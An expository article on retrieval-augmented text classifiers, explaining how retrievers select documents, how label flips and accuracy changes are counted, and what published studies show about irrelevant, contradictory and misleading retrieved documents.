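# How retrieved context makes classifier predictions sensitive to misleading or contradictory documents

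## Classifiers that read retrieved documents, and how changed labels are counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. For example, a mail filter labels each message "spam" or "not spam", and a search engine predicts from a query whether the user wants to buy something or look something up. Most recent classifiers are neural language models that compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one.

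Some texts give the model very little information. *QUILL* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper on sorting search queries by intent, gives the example "ua 1234". Few people would recognise this as a United Airlines flight, but a search returns pages about the flight, and anyone who has seen them can label the query. A *retrieval-augmented classifier* automates this by looking up documents for the input and reading both before assigning a label. The text that needs a label is called the *query*, whether it is a search query, a claim in a news story, a customer's message or a request to a chatbot.

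A *retriever* first scores the documents in a collection against the query and returns the k best, called the *top k*. A template then joins the query and these documents into one input. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) write this step as T(x, R_k(x)), where x is the query, R_k(x) the top k documents and T the template. The model computes its probabilities from the whole input and outputs a label. The input is a single run of text in which only the template's wording separates the query from the documents, and any word in it can change the label.

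The documents, or the parts of them that fit, are called the *retrieved context*, and they usually take up most of the input. In the e-commerce data that Srinivasan and colleagues used, the median query is 5 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the titles of up to ten search results together have a median length of 157. The query therefore makes up about 3% of the input.

The retrieved context depends on the task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that page titles and web addresses were enough to help classify query intent. Claim checking, where the labels are usually "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", needs passages of evidence. A safety classifier, which decides whether a user's request or the chatbot's reply is harmful, may read the passages the chatbot looked up. For legal categories, the context can be examples that are already labelled. *Exploring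 Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that looks up clauses in its own training set, cuts each to 64 tokens and reads them alongside the new clause.

Retrieval can also propose the label itself. In *HIRA* (2026), a system for sorting documents in regulated industries, each retrieved document adds its score to the total of the class it belongs to. If the leading class has a large enough share, the system outputs it at once. Otherwise a language model checks the label, and a person handles the cases where its confidence is too low.

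### How a retriever chooses

Retrievers match either words or meanings. The standard word-matching method is BM25, a formula that gives a document a score for each query word it contains and adds the scores up:

score = Σ idf(t) · tf / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

Here tf is the number of times the word t occurs in the document, and idf(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are often near 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, one occurrence in a document of average length adds 0.4 of the word's weight to the score and ten add 0.87, so each repetition adds less than the one before. A rare word or a number can dominate the total.

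Embedding retrieval compares lists of numbers instead. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, that each turn a text into 768 numbers (its embedding). The score of a question and a passage is the dot product of their embeddings, and training raises it for pairs that belong together. In their example, an embedding retriever can match the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to a passage about "the villain Sauron" that doesn't contain the words "bad guy", a match BM25 would struggle to make.

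Neither BM25 nor embedding retrieval is better everywhere. In tests by Karpukhin and colleagues, embedding retrieval placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, because people wrote each SQuAD question while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested both methods on 511,959 documents imitating a company's files. With the same language model writing the answers, BM25 scored 50.5 and the embedding retriever 29.9, though they tried only one embedding model in that test, and it was fairly small. Running both methods and merging the results is now standard practice, according to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026).

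The choice of retriever matters for labels because different retrievers fail on different queries. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25 with the embedding model E5 on 3,452 questions from Natural Questions. The number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten rose from 1,600 to 2,959, but 63 questions lost the relevant passages that BM25 had found. A classifier using E5 would have had to label those 63 from worse material.

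### Queries and documents that cause trouble

Suppose a claim checker receives the sentence "The Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", taken from a Sydney newspaper. The query is *under-specified*, meaning that its words alone do not determine the correct label. Sydney's Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and Auckland's opened in 1959. The newspaper meant Sydney's, so the correct label is "supported".

The results may include a page listing the tolls on the Sydney bridge. This page is an *irrelevant document*, one that carries no evidence about which label is right. It may still rank high because "Harbour" and "Bridge" appear in every second line. This is *surface overlap*, meaning shared words, names or numbers that do not reflect shared meaning, and both kinds of retriever can rank a document higher because of it.

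A second page gives the opening date of the Sydney bridge as 1930. It is a *contradictory document* because it asserts something incompatible with the correct label and with any other page that has the date right. Such pages can occur without anyone planting them. Wang and colleagues found 326 documents in the company files they used that covered the same topic as a correct document but had the wrong version, date or decision.

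An accurate encyclopedia entry on the Auckland bridge can still move the classifier to "refuted". If it does, it is a *misleading document*, which is one that moves the classifier towards a wrong label, whether or not it states anything false.

These categories overlap because irrelevance and contradiction depend on a page's content, while whether a page is misleading depends on its effect on a particular classifier. The page with the wrong date can mislead one model but not another, and even the toll page can mislead. Adding the toll page to the context is a *perturbation*, a change to the query or context that should leave the correct label unchanged. Removing the only page with the right date is not a perturbation, because a careful reader might then reasonably answer "not enough information".

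### Counting the changes

A *flip* is a change of predicted label between two versions of the same case, for instance with and without documents. The *flip rate* is the share of cases with a flip. Computing it doesn't require the correct labels, so She and colleagues could use it on thousands of unlabelled chatbot replies. If the correct labels are known, we can also distinguish *helpful flips* (from wrong to right) from *harmful flips* (from right to wrong).

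Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, and it connects to flips by simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 queries, of which a classifier labels 700 correctly on its own. With documents it repairs 120 of its mistakes and breaks 50 labels that were right:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 650 | 50 (broken) |
| Wrong without documents | 120 (repaired) | 180 |

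Accuracy without documents is (650 + 50) / 1,000, and with them (650 + 120) / 1,000. The 650 cancel, which leaves

change in accuracy = share repaired − share broken.

Accuracy therefore rises by 7 points (12% minus 5%), from 70% to 77%. At least 170 labels have changed, so the flip rate is at least 17%. It could be higher because the 180 queries in the last cell, which are wrong both times, can change from one wrong label to another if there are three or more labels. If 30 of them do, the flip rate is 20%.

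Readers can't work out from accuracy alone how many labels retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong. On a test set of 1,000 examples, accuracy would rise from 70% to 77% if retrieval corrected 70 labels and made none wrong, or if it corrected 300 and made 230 wrong.

Retrieval can correct many answers while making nearly as many wrong. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images from online communities, letting a large model search for information corrected 33 of its 252 answers and made 28 right answers wrong. Nearly a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong, for a net gain of five. Irankhah and Arif's formula for the uncertainty of a net count gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +20, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The interval for the 1,000 queries above is 45 to 95. The balance was better in *Return or Revise?* (2026), where a model revised its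 draft answers after reading retrieved passages, correcting 9.32% of the drafts and making 3.05% wrong. Both are question-answering tests, but the identity holds for any output that is either right or wrong.

Published rates of harm are hard to compare because researchers divide by different things. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies "negative flips" when a new image classifier replaces an old one, and divides by all cases. The 50 broken labels above would then give a rate of 5%. Irankhah and Arif divide by the cases that were right before, which gives 7.1%. She and colleagues also report harmful flips as a share of all flips, which would be 29% if no label changed from one wrong label to another. Some studies also measure harm only on selected cases. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026), on assistants that follow a user's gaze, measures harmful flips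 over 648 cases chosen because all three retrieved earlier predictions were wrong, so a high rate there would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

The definition of "flip" varies between papers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these changes would have raised the multiple-choice flip counts by roughly 20 to 40%.

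Their study also gives a reason to be careful with repairs. They compressed language models by storing the weights with less precision, which adds no knowledge, yet about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model's wrong answers tend to be the ones it was least confident in, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. When they compressed the largest Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits by one method, 13.2% of its wrong answers on an exam benchmark changed, against 5.0% of its right ones, and some of the wrong ones became correct. Some of the labels that retrieval "repairs" are presumably also corrected by luck, so a repaired label alone does not prove that the document supplied evidence.

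A low flip rate does not prove quality either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, points out that a model that keeps the same wrong answer never flips. One remedy tested in the paper lowered the flip rate partly by making the model settle on a wrong option for some questions.

In claim checking, it also matters which label the classifier changes to. A change from "supported" to "not enough information" is an *abstention*, meaning the classifier declines to decide. Most users would mind this less than a change to "refuted", although both count as harmful flips if the claim was true. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports verdict flips on 984 claims when the trust labels attached to the evidence are swapped. Of the 29 claims that flipped in at least four of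 five baseline runs, 24 did so mainly through abstention and 5 through reversal. Reversals were also rare in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), where at most 2.98% of predictions switched directly between support and refute as evidence was removed in steps. Neither result covers adding a new page that argues for the opposite label, where one would expect more reversals.

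### What different studies can show

Comparisons of accuracy with and without retrieval measure the net effect on realistic queries, but they seldom show which document caused an error. To find out, researchers read the failures one by one. These error analyses identify recurring causes, such as a page that matches a query's words in the wrong sense. They are less informative about how often such pages cause errors, because few people read the successes as closely to see how often the same kind of page did no harm. Formal models derive how strong a document must be to overturn the *prior*, the classifier's distribution over labels before it reads any retrieved document. The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about how the classifier weighs what it reads.

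The best evidence about causes comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers reword the query or add a single document and keep everything else the same. If labels then flip more often than they do when the same input is run twice, the change is responsible. However, the added text is often artificial, and a paragraph written to deceive a model may be more or less persuasive than what a retriever would find. Tests that use misleading pages from the real web avoid this problem but give up some control. Tests of remedies need to count both the correct labels that documents make wrong and the wrong labels that they correct, because a classifier that ignored its documents would score zero on both.

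## Accuracy with and without retrieval

Using search results to label queries predates large language models. Teams in the 2005 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used web search to help sort queries into 67 categories. In *Robust Classification of Rare Queries Using Web Knowledge*, Broder, Fontoura and colleagues (2007) tried this at Yahoo with about 6,000 categories. They concentrated on rare queries, which give a classifier almost nothing to learn from. Their examples of uninformative queries include "SD450", which brings up pages about Canon cameras, and "nc4200", which brings up pages about Compaq laptops.

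Their system labels the result pages, and the pages then vote on the query:

P(C | q) = Σ P(C | d) · P(d | q)

The sum runs over the retrieved pages d. P(C | d) is the probability that page d belongs to category C, and P(d | q) is the page's weight, which was equal for all pages in most of the experiments. With ten equally weighted pages, a single page can move a category's score by at most 0.1, but this limit doesn't apply to a language model that takes all ten pages in one input.

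The formula assumes that once the page is known, the query adds no information about the category. Broder and colleagues note that this assumption fails for "jaguar" (an animal or a car) and "apple", and they set such queries aside as impossible to classify. Their results are more about obscure queries than ambiguous ones.

The system was tested on two sets of 1,000 rare queries. A typical query in the first set appeared once in a month of search logs, and a typical query in the second didn't appear at all. Trained editors judged the top three categories for each query. Precision, the share of proposed categories that the editors accepted, was 0.72 on the first set, compared with 0.534 for a classifier that didn't use search results. On the second set, it was 0.509, compared with 0.365.

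This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using search results, because the baseline, the classifier then running in a major search engine, also differed from the new system in other ways. Comparisons between versions of the new system are better evidence that the pages themselves mattered. With the same search engine, precision was 0.72 using full pages and 0.586 using short result summaries. In another test, precision rose from 0.706 with 10 results to 0.807 with 40. It then fell to 0.798 with 50, which the researchers attributed to noise from less relevant pages, though a drop that small could be chance.

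Retrieval could not help with some queries. The search engine returned no results for 8% of the first set and 15% of the second. About 5% of queries contained random strings such as telephone numbers, and about another 5% concerned events too recent for the search engine to cover.

### QUILL: the same model with and without search results

By 2022 it was unclear whether retrieval still helped classifiers, since language models had already been trained on a great deal of web text. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this with mT5, a multilingual language model from Google that comes in several sizes. They trained it to predict the intent of a query, once with the titles and web addresses of up to ten search results added to the query and once with the query alone.

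The main dataset has 36,000 labelled e-commerce queries for training and 4,000 for testing. The model must decide whether the user has a particular intent, similar to wanting to buy something. Google published only the changes relative to the Base model given the query alone. The first figure in each cell of the table is ROC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the model scores a random query with the intent above a random query without it. The second is PR, which summarises how precise the model stays as it finds more of the queries with the intent.

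| Model size | Query only | With titles and addresses | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 / 0 | +4.3% / +4.6% | 4.3 / 4.6 |
| XL | +2.7% / +3.1% | +6.3% / +6.7% | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| XXL | +3.0% / +3.3% | +6.4% / +6.9% | 3.4 / 3.6 |

Giving the Base model search results helped more than replacing it with XXL, which has billions of parameters. The gain from retrieval was slightly smaller in the larger models, but still far above the half-point difference that the researchers count as significant on this dataset.

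Some of the gain might come from having more words, whatever their source. To test this, the researchers tried an in-house Google system that adds related terms to a query without retrieving anything. It raised ROC by 2.6%, about half the gain from web addresses alone (5.3%) or titles alone (4.8%). Addresses and titles together gave only 4.3% in the comparison of model sizes, so if those runs are comparable, adding titles to the addresses made the Base model slightly worse.

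The second dataset, Orcas-I, is public and sorts queries into five kinds of intent. The measure is micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each query has exactly one label. The Base model scored 69.8 on the query alone. Adding titles raised the score by 6.3%, adding addresses by 8.2%, and adding both by 9.0%.

These figures may be optimistic. The documents came with the dataset, which builds on a collection of queries paired with the pages users clicked. Nearly two thirds of the queries had just one page. A clicked page is probably a better guide to intent than a retriever's top ten results.

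To see where the gain came from, Srinivasan and colleagues looked at individual Orcas-I queries that only the model with documents labelled correctly. For example, "bengals" came with a Yahoo Sports page about the Cincinnati football team, "pah compounds" with the Wikipedia article on polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, and "launch tech usa" with the company's own site. In each case, as with the flight query "ua 1234", the page identifies something that the query only names or abbreviates. The researchers describe unclear queries, abbreviations and technical terms as common among these queries, but they give no counts, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from them.

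The losses came mostly from inaccurate retrieval, but the researchers report only the net gain, not how many correct labels became wrong when the documents were added. They also did not vary the quality of the retrieved pages, which they list as a limitation, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain would remain with a worse search engine.

Short queries were still hard for large language models to classify as of 2024. *In a Few Words* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on Orcas-I with no documents, giving it only definitions of the categories. The 8-billion-parameter version had a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across the five categories) of 0.377, and the 70-billion-parameter version had 0.610. The dataset's own classifier scored 0.743. Today's models are much stronger than Llama 3.1 and would probably do better.

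### Keeping part of the gain without the documents

A search engine has to classify a query almost instantly, and reading ten results is slow. Language models compare every token in the input with every other one, so an input ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Srinivasan and colleagues got around this with distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. They did it in two steps:

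1. A "Professor" model reads each query with its web addresses and labels 4 million unlabelled e-commerce queries. A "Teacher" model learns from these labels. It reads the query and some related terms but no documents.
2. The Teacher, which is much cheaper to run, labels all 128 million unlabelled queries. A small "Student" model with four layers learns from those labels and reads nothing except the query.

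The Student is the model that would run in the search engine. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary student the same way, but its teacher had learned from the human-labelled queries instead of from the Professor.

| Model | What it reads when used | ROC | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | query and web addresses | +5.3% | +5.7% |
| Teacher | query and related terms | +3.4% | +2.9% |
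| Student | query | +2.0% | +1.5% |
| Ordinary student | query | −0.9% | −1.6% |

The Student keeps a bit over a third of the Professor's gain in ROC and about a quarter of its gain in PR. It beats the ordinary student by about 3 points on both measures. The intermediate Teacher is useful, since a student trained directly on the Professor's labels gained only 1.1% in ROC, even with 32 million labelled queries.

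It is less certain that the documents account for the whole improvement, because the Teacher was trained on 4 million examples and the ordinary student's teacher on only 36,000. The study didn't have a Professor without documents label the same 4 million queries, which would have separated the effect of the documents from that of the extra examples. On Orcas-I, much less of the Professor's improvement carried over to the Teacher. The Professor was 8.2% better than the query-only model but the Teacher was only 1.1% better, possibly because a model can't memorise what every obscure name refers to.

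Distillation partly protects against misleading documents. The Student classifies without retrieved pages, so a misleading page can't change its label when it is in use. But if a misleading page caused the Professor to produce a wrong label during training, that label could pass to the Teacher and then to the Student.

Companies still use versions of this method. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) describes a system in which a GPT model reads web results and marks the brands and attributes in 1.2 million shopping queries. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model is then trained on these annotations. It beat the older BERT models by 3.9% in F1 on attributes and 2.7% on brands. BERT is far smaller, so the improvement could come from model size as much as from the web results.

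### Product searches and customer messages

In product search, the missing information is often a locally known name. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who types only "Anseong", a Korean city known for its noodle soup. The task is to classify how another brand's spicy beef noodles relate to this query. The classifier predicted "irrelevant" without retrieval, but correctly predicted "substitute" when given the retrieved product title "Nongshim Anseong Noodle Soup".

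Human raters also checked whether the retrieved text captured the meaning of the query without adding noise. It did in 65% of cases with BM25 and 88% with the best embedding retriever, so even the best retriever gave the classifier faulty context for about one query in eight. *Learning to Trust* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where the rare and fast-changing queries that most need outside context get context that is noisy and inconsistent.

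In customer service, a message may be clear, but a model can't know how the company divides its customers' problems into hundreds of categories. In *REIC*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Amazon that retrieves the ten earlier messages most similar to a new one, along with their correct labels. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters computes a probability for each of those labels, and the system outputs the most probable one.

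If the correct label is not among the ten, REIC cannot choose it. The researchers removed such cases from the training data but kept them in the 5,364-message test set.

REIC had an F1 of 0.572, compared with 0.516 for RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned without retrieval. REIC can only choose from retrieved labels, so it has no version without retrieval to compare with. The fairest available comparison uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without fine-tuning. Its F1 was 0.329 with the same 20 examples for every message and 0.419 with examples retrieved for each one. The retrieved examples also point Claude to a few plausible labels, which may account for much of the 9-point gain.

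Unlike the QUILL team, Zhang and colleagues varied the retriever. REIC's accuracy was 0.564 with the embedding model MPNet, 0.532 with BM25 and 0.457 with Contriever, another embedding model. This spread of almost 11 points is about twice REIC's lead over RoBERTa in F1, so a poor choice of retriever could cancel the benefit of retrieval.

The researchers also trained REIC only on messages about retail orders, which have around 70 distinct labels, and tested it on messages about devices and digital products, which have over 800. REIC's accuracy on the device messages fell from 0.573 to 0.283. Claude scored 0.389 on the same messages with retrieved examples and 0.308 with fixed ones. Fine-tuning had made the smaller model good at using familiar kinds of examples, but this skill carried over poorly to new labels.

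Retrieval can help even on tasks that don't seem to need outside facts. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Knowledge Filtering for Retrieval-Augmented Discriminative Tasks*, used Wikipedia sentences to help classify short texts by sentiment, grammaticality or question type. Their main comparison is hard to interpret because the systems with and without retrieval use different language models. In a separate test on four datasets, as they increased the number of retrieved sentences from zero to ten, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

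### Checking statements against rules that change

The cleanest recent comparison uses longer inputs. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, where later orders keep amending earlier ones. In one task, the model has to decide whether each of 498 statements about the rules is accurate. About half of the statements contain an altered detail. For example, in one statement officers may examine up to 10% of green-channel passengers at random, but the limit in the 2011 rules is 5%.

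The statements are full sentences, so the model has no trouble working out what they mean. What it lacks is knowledge of the rules. Nine models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the statements from memory, then with up to ten retrieved clauses, and then with the full source documents behind each statement. The averages were:

| | From memory | Retrieved clauses | Full source documents |
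|---|---|---|---|
| Altered statements caught | 78.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Accurate statements cleared | 30.8% | 69.3% | 64.2% |

Without retrieval, the models called most statements wrong, whether or not they were accurate. Their overall accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 51.6% for always answering "wrong". Retrieval raised accuracy to about 82%. Roughly 70% of that improvement came from accurate statements that the models stopped rejecting, so measuring only the share of altered statements caught would miss most of the benefit.

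The models still rejected 31% of the accurate statements when given the retrieved clauses. They did slightly worse with the full documents, even though these always contained the relevant rule. Sobhani and colleagues suggest that a longer text contains more passages that seem to conflict with a correct statement.

They also counted corrected answers and newly wrong answers separately, which most comparisons of this kind don't do. Across all eight tasks in their benchmark, the full source documents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 37.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.5%. The models had answered 33.9% of the questions correctly from memory, so the documents made about one in six of those answers wrong. Every question in this test came with its own source documents, but a retriever also returns wrong ones, and some claim-checking systems do worse with retrieved pages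 than with none.

Retrieving a correct document can change a model's answer from right to wrong. Without retrieval, Gemini correctly answered that Bangladesh's Advance Rulings Rules came into force on June 5, 2016. When it received the official notification, which is dated in the Bangla calendar, it misread the date and changed its answer to June 2.

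## Error analyses: documents that match the words but not the meaning

Gemini misread the Bangla date in the customs notification even though it had the right document in its input. Other errors occur because the retriever returns the wrong page. Improving the retriever won't fix misreadings, and a better model can do little when the evidence is missing. Researchers distinguish the two cases by checking what was in the classifier's input for each error.

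### From a shared word to a wrong label

Srinivasan and colleagues report two Orcas-I queries that their model classified correctly on its own but misclassified when it also read retrieved web addresses. The query "noun university" came with the address of Wikipedia's article on nouns, and "airbed uk" came with the address of the British Airbnb site.

The labels come from *ORCAS-I* (2022), which divides queries into navigational (the user wants a particular site), transactional (the user wants to buy or do something) and informational. It splits informational queries into factual, instrumental (how to do something) and all others.

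"Noun university" almost certainly refers to the National Open University of Nigeria, which goes by the acronym NOUN. Most people who type it probably want the university's website, which would make the query navigational. The error probably happened in three steps:

1. The query and the Wikipedia article share the word "noun", which is an acronym in one and a part of speech in the other.
2. The article's address went into the model's input next to the two-word query.
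3. People often visit an encyclopedia to look up a fact, so the model took the Wikipedia address as a sign of factual intent.

The paper doesn't give the labels for this query, so the third step is a reconstruction based on the researchers' general finding that Wikipedia results came up too often and pushed the model towards "factual". The model received only the article's address. The article itself is accurate, but it is irrelevant to the query and became misleading.

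The training data may have made this worse. The training queries were labelled by hand-written rules. According to *In a Few Words*, the rules for some intents use the clicked page as well as the query, and the ORCAS-I researchers tuned their rules to the most visited sites. A model trained on such labels could learn to predict a label directly from a familiar web address. Human experts labelled the 1,000 test queries, so this shortcut would show up there as errors. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

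The query "airbed uk" is less clear. It looks like a search for an inflatable mattress, and Srinivasan and colleagues blame inaccurate retrieval for losses of this kind. But the pages in Orcas-I come from Bing's click logs, so someone who typed "airbed uk" clicked on Airbnb and may have been looking for that site.

Srinivasan and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and give no counts, so they show how a shared word can lead to a wrong label but not how often it does. Short queries are presumably the most prone to this error. Queries in this collection average 3.25 words, so one word with two senses can be a third of the query.

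### Why retrievers return such pages

BM25 could easily make the "noun" mistake. Suppose "noun" has a weight of 6 and "university" a weight of 3, and all pages are of average length. The university's homepage spells out its name, so it contains "NOUN" only once and "university" three times, and scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.67 × 3 = 4.4. The Wikipedia article contains "noun" a hundred times and never contains "university", but it scores 0.985 × 6 = 5.9, so BM25 ranks the wrong page first.

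Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, measured how much retrievers depend on shared words by searching for classical Arabic poems with BM25 and nine embedding models. For the 80 queries that quoted at least three consecutive words of the poem, BM25 always ranked the poem in the top five. For the 164 queries without a quotation, it did so 62% of the time. The strongest embedding model dropped less, from 86% to 65%.

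They then replaced the verses in the index with prose explanations and looked at which queries this helped. On a collection searched with abstract descriptions, BM25's success depended mostly on whether the explanation shared more words with the query (correlation 0.61), and less on how close the explanation's embedding was to the query's (0.35). For all nine embedding models, embedding closeness predicted success better than shared words did.

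In one test, a language model scored the poems that ten retrievers returned for 200 queries that named only a theme, such as greying hair and its effect on the psyche. BM25 ranked first for returning poems that repeat the query's words but last for overall quality. Two other judging models ranked it ninth overall. Poetry is an extreme case, because a poem about grief may never use the word "grief".

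Embedding retrieval would probably separate pages about grammar from pages about universities. Its typical error is to retrieve pages that are on the right topic but contain no evidence. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is lemon effective for curing cancer?". A retriever may rank pages that discuss lemons and cancer, including misinformation, above the clinical evidence.

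To test this, they cut reports of clinical trials into short passages. Each of 1,916 queries asked how one treatment compared with another on some outcome, and the retriever had to find the passage in the report that answered it. All the passages in a report cover roughly the same topic, so matching the topic helps little. Without further training, the embedding model Contriever ranked a passage with the evidence first for only 3% of queries. Training it on ordinary "hard negatives", wrong passages that are hard to tell from right ones, raised this to 17%. Using the most subjectively worded passages from the same report as negatives raised it to 26%.

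The 3% figure probably understates Contriever's performance, because the researchers took its embedding from one special token, whereas its designers trained it to average over all tokens. The comparison between the two trained versions is sounder, and even the better version put the wrong passage first about three times out of four. These results all come from a single dataset.

Document length also affects retrieval scores. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models scored an evidence sentence higher on its own than when the rest of its document followed it. An embedding summarises the whole text, so unrelated material dilutes the evidence. A short page without evidence can therefore outrank a long page that has it.

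Neither BM25 nor embedding retrieval separates a document that supports a statement from one that denies it, since a denial usually has the same topic and most of the same words. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *SPARSECL* why closeness between embeddings can't represent contradiction. Suppose a retriever places contradictory texts within 20 degrees of each other. One passage states that ice hockey is played on ice, a second paraphrases it, and a third states that the game is played on grass. The first two both contradict the third, so each lies within 20 degrees of it, which puts them within 40 degrees of each other. Since those two passages agree, closeness would have to represent both agreement and contradiction.

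Their experiment suggests that off-the-shelf embedding models rank contradictions of a passage just behind its paraphrases and ahead of almost everything else. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage, and the retriever had to find the contradictions using one of the paraphrases as the query. The measure was NDCG@10, which is 1 when all the contradictions are at the top of the list. The models scored about 0.60, close to the 0.62 a retriever would score if it listed the other two paraphrases first and the three contradictions next.

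The researchers then trained a second set of embeddings in which contradictory texts differ sharply in a few coordinates and hardly at all in the others. Combining this signal with ordinary closeness raised the scores to between 0.87 and 0.98. Ordinary closeness therefore misses information in the text that is needed to recognise a contradiction.

Xu and colleagues also added contradictions to two collections and searched them with the original questions. Over 40% of the contradictions added for a question's answer passages appeared in the top ten results for that question. A claim checker that uses such a retriever would often receive both a true statement and its contradiction, and would have to determine which is correct.

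The opposite can also happen, when copies of a claim crowd out its denial. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of paraphrases of each argument in a debate collection from one to three, one embedding model's score for finding the counter-argument fell from 0.47 to 0.23. A false claim that many sites repeat could push its rebuttal out of the top k in the same way.

### Missing labels and wrong choices

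The failed component is easiest to identify when the retriever returns candidate labels, because the right label is either on the list or not. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) studied such a system at Amazon in *From Confusion to Clarity*. Their main example has 351 product categories from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. An embedding model retrieves the ten categories closest to the product's description, and the language model Qwen3-32B picks one.

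For 14% of products, the right category at the finest level was missing from the ten retrieved candidates (a *retrieval miss*). When it was on the list, Qwen still chose a different category 15.5% of the time (a *reader miss*).

To reduce the retrieval misses, Gupta and colleagues ran the system on its training data and counted which categories it confused. Whenever the system retrieved a category, they also added the category most often confused with it, in either direction, to the candidate list. This gave 18 candidates on average and raised the share of products with the right category on the list from 86% to 98.1%. Retrieving 20 categories instead raised it only to 92.4%.

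The longer list also contained more plausible wrong answers, and reader misses rose to 21.9%. A language model then examined the training errors and wrote a rule for telling apart each commonly confused pair. With the relevant rules in the prompt, reader misses fell to 17.1%. The last column of the table combines both kinds of miss. For the first row, it is 14% + 86% × 15.5%, or about 27%.

| Candidates and instructions | Right label missing | Wrong choice when present | Wrong overall |
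|---|---|---|---|
| Ten retrieved labels | 14% | 15.5% | 27% |
| With rules only | 14% | 13.1% | 25% |
| With partners only | 1.9% | 21.9% | 23% |
| With partners and rules | 1.9% | 17.1% | 19% |

Adding partners put the right label on the list for another 12% of products, but the overall error rate fell by only 4 points. These products may have been harder to classify, or the extra candidates may have drawn the model away from answers it had been getting right. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many right answers became wrong, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

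The trade-off also appeared in the other two datasets. On legal clauses, partners raised reader misses from 16.6% to 24.9%, and rules lowered them only to 22.5%. On research abstracts, partners raised misses from 31.9% to 38.8%, and rules lowered them to 34.0%.

Many of the rules concern surface overlap. One deals with the word "plant", which appears in listings both for living plants and for plant containers, though the containers belong under gardening tools. Another separates bar glasses from everyday glasses, because sellers call both "tumblers". The number of such rules is weak evidence that surface overlap caused the errors, because the prompt told the model to identify the surface similarity behind each error, and it would probably have done so whatever the cause. The three authors checked 50 of the rules and accepted 87% on average.

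With partners and rules, 737 of the 3,880 test products still had the wrong label. Only 73 were retrieval misses. Another 153 involved duplicate categories, such as two for car interiors, which no classifier could reliably distinguish using a product description. A further 230 came from categories that overlap, such as "western wear" and "fusion wear". A good part of the apparent misreading is therefore a problem with the list of labels. The researchers attributed the remaining 281 errors to rare categories and other causes.

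### Tracing errors in a claim checker

Researchers can trace a claim-checking error only if someone has marked which passages contain the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used 293 claims from three datasets with such annotations. FEVER has claims about facts in Wikipedia, and FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to fool automatic checkers. AVeriTeC has real-world claims, two thirds of them refuted, with evidence from the web.

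Their system combines BM25 with embedding retrieval, reranks the results and gives up to eight passages to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning, marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, and fills in a verdict. A program then checks the verdict against four rules:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
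- For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- If the model marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", the model must confirm in a second call that the passages establish who said what and when.

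If a verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information".

In the first test, the system searched small collections that held only passages the annotators had selected, so it could hardly fail to find the evidence. Of the 293 claims, 228 had marked evidence, and the model received all of it for 226. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. In 56 of these cases, the model had the complete evidence. In two others, the system had dropped some evidence when it cut the results to eight passages, and the remaining four were technical failures.

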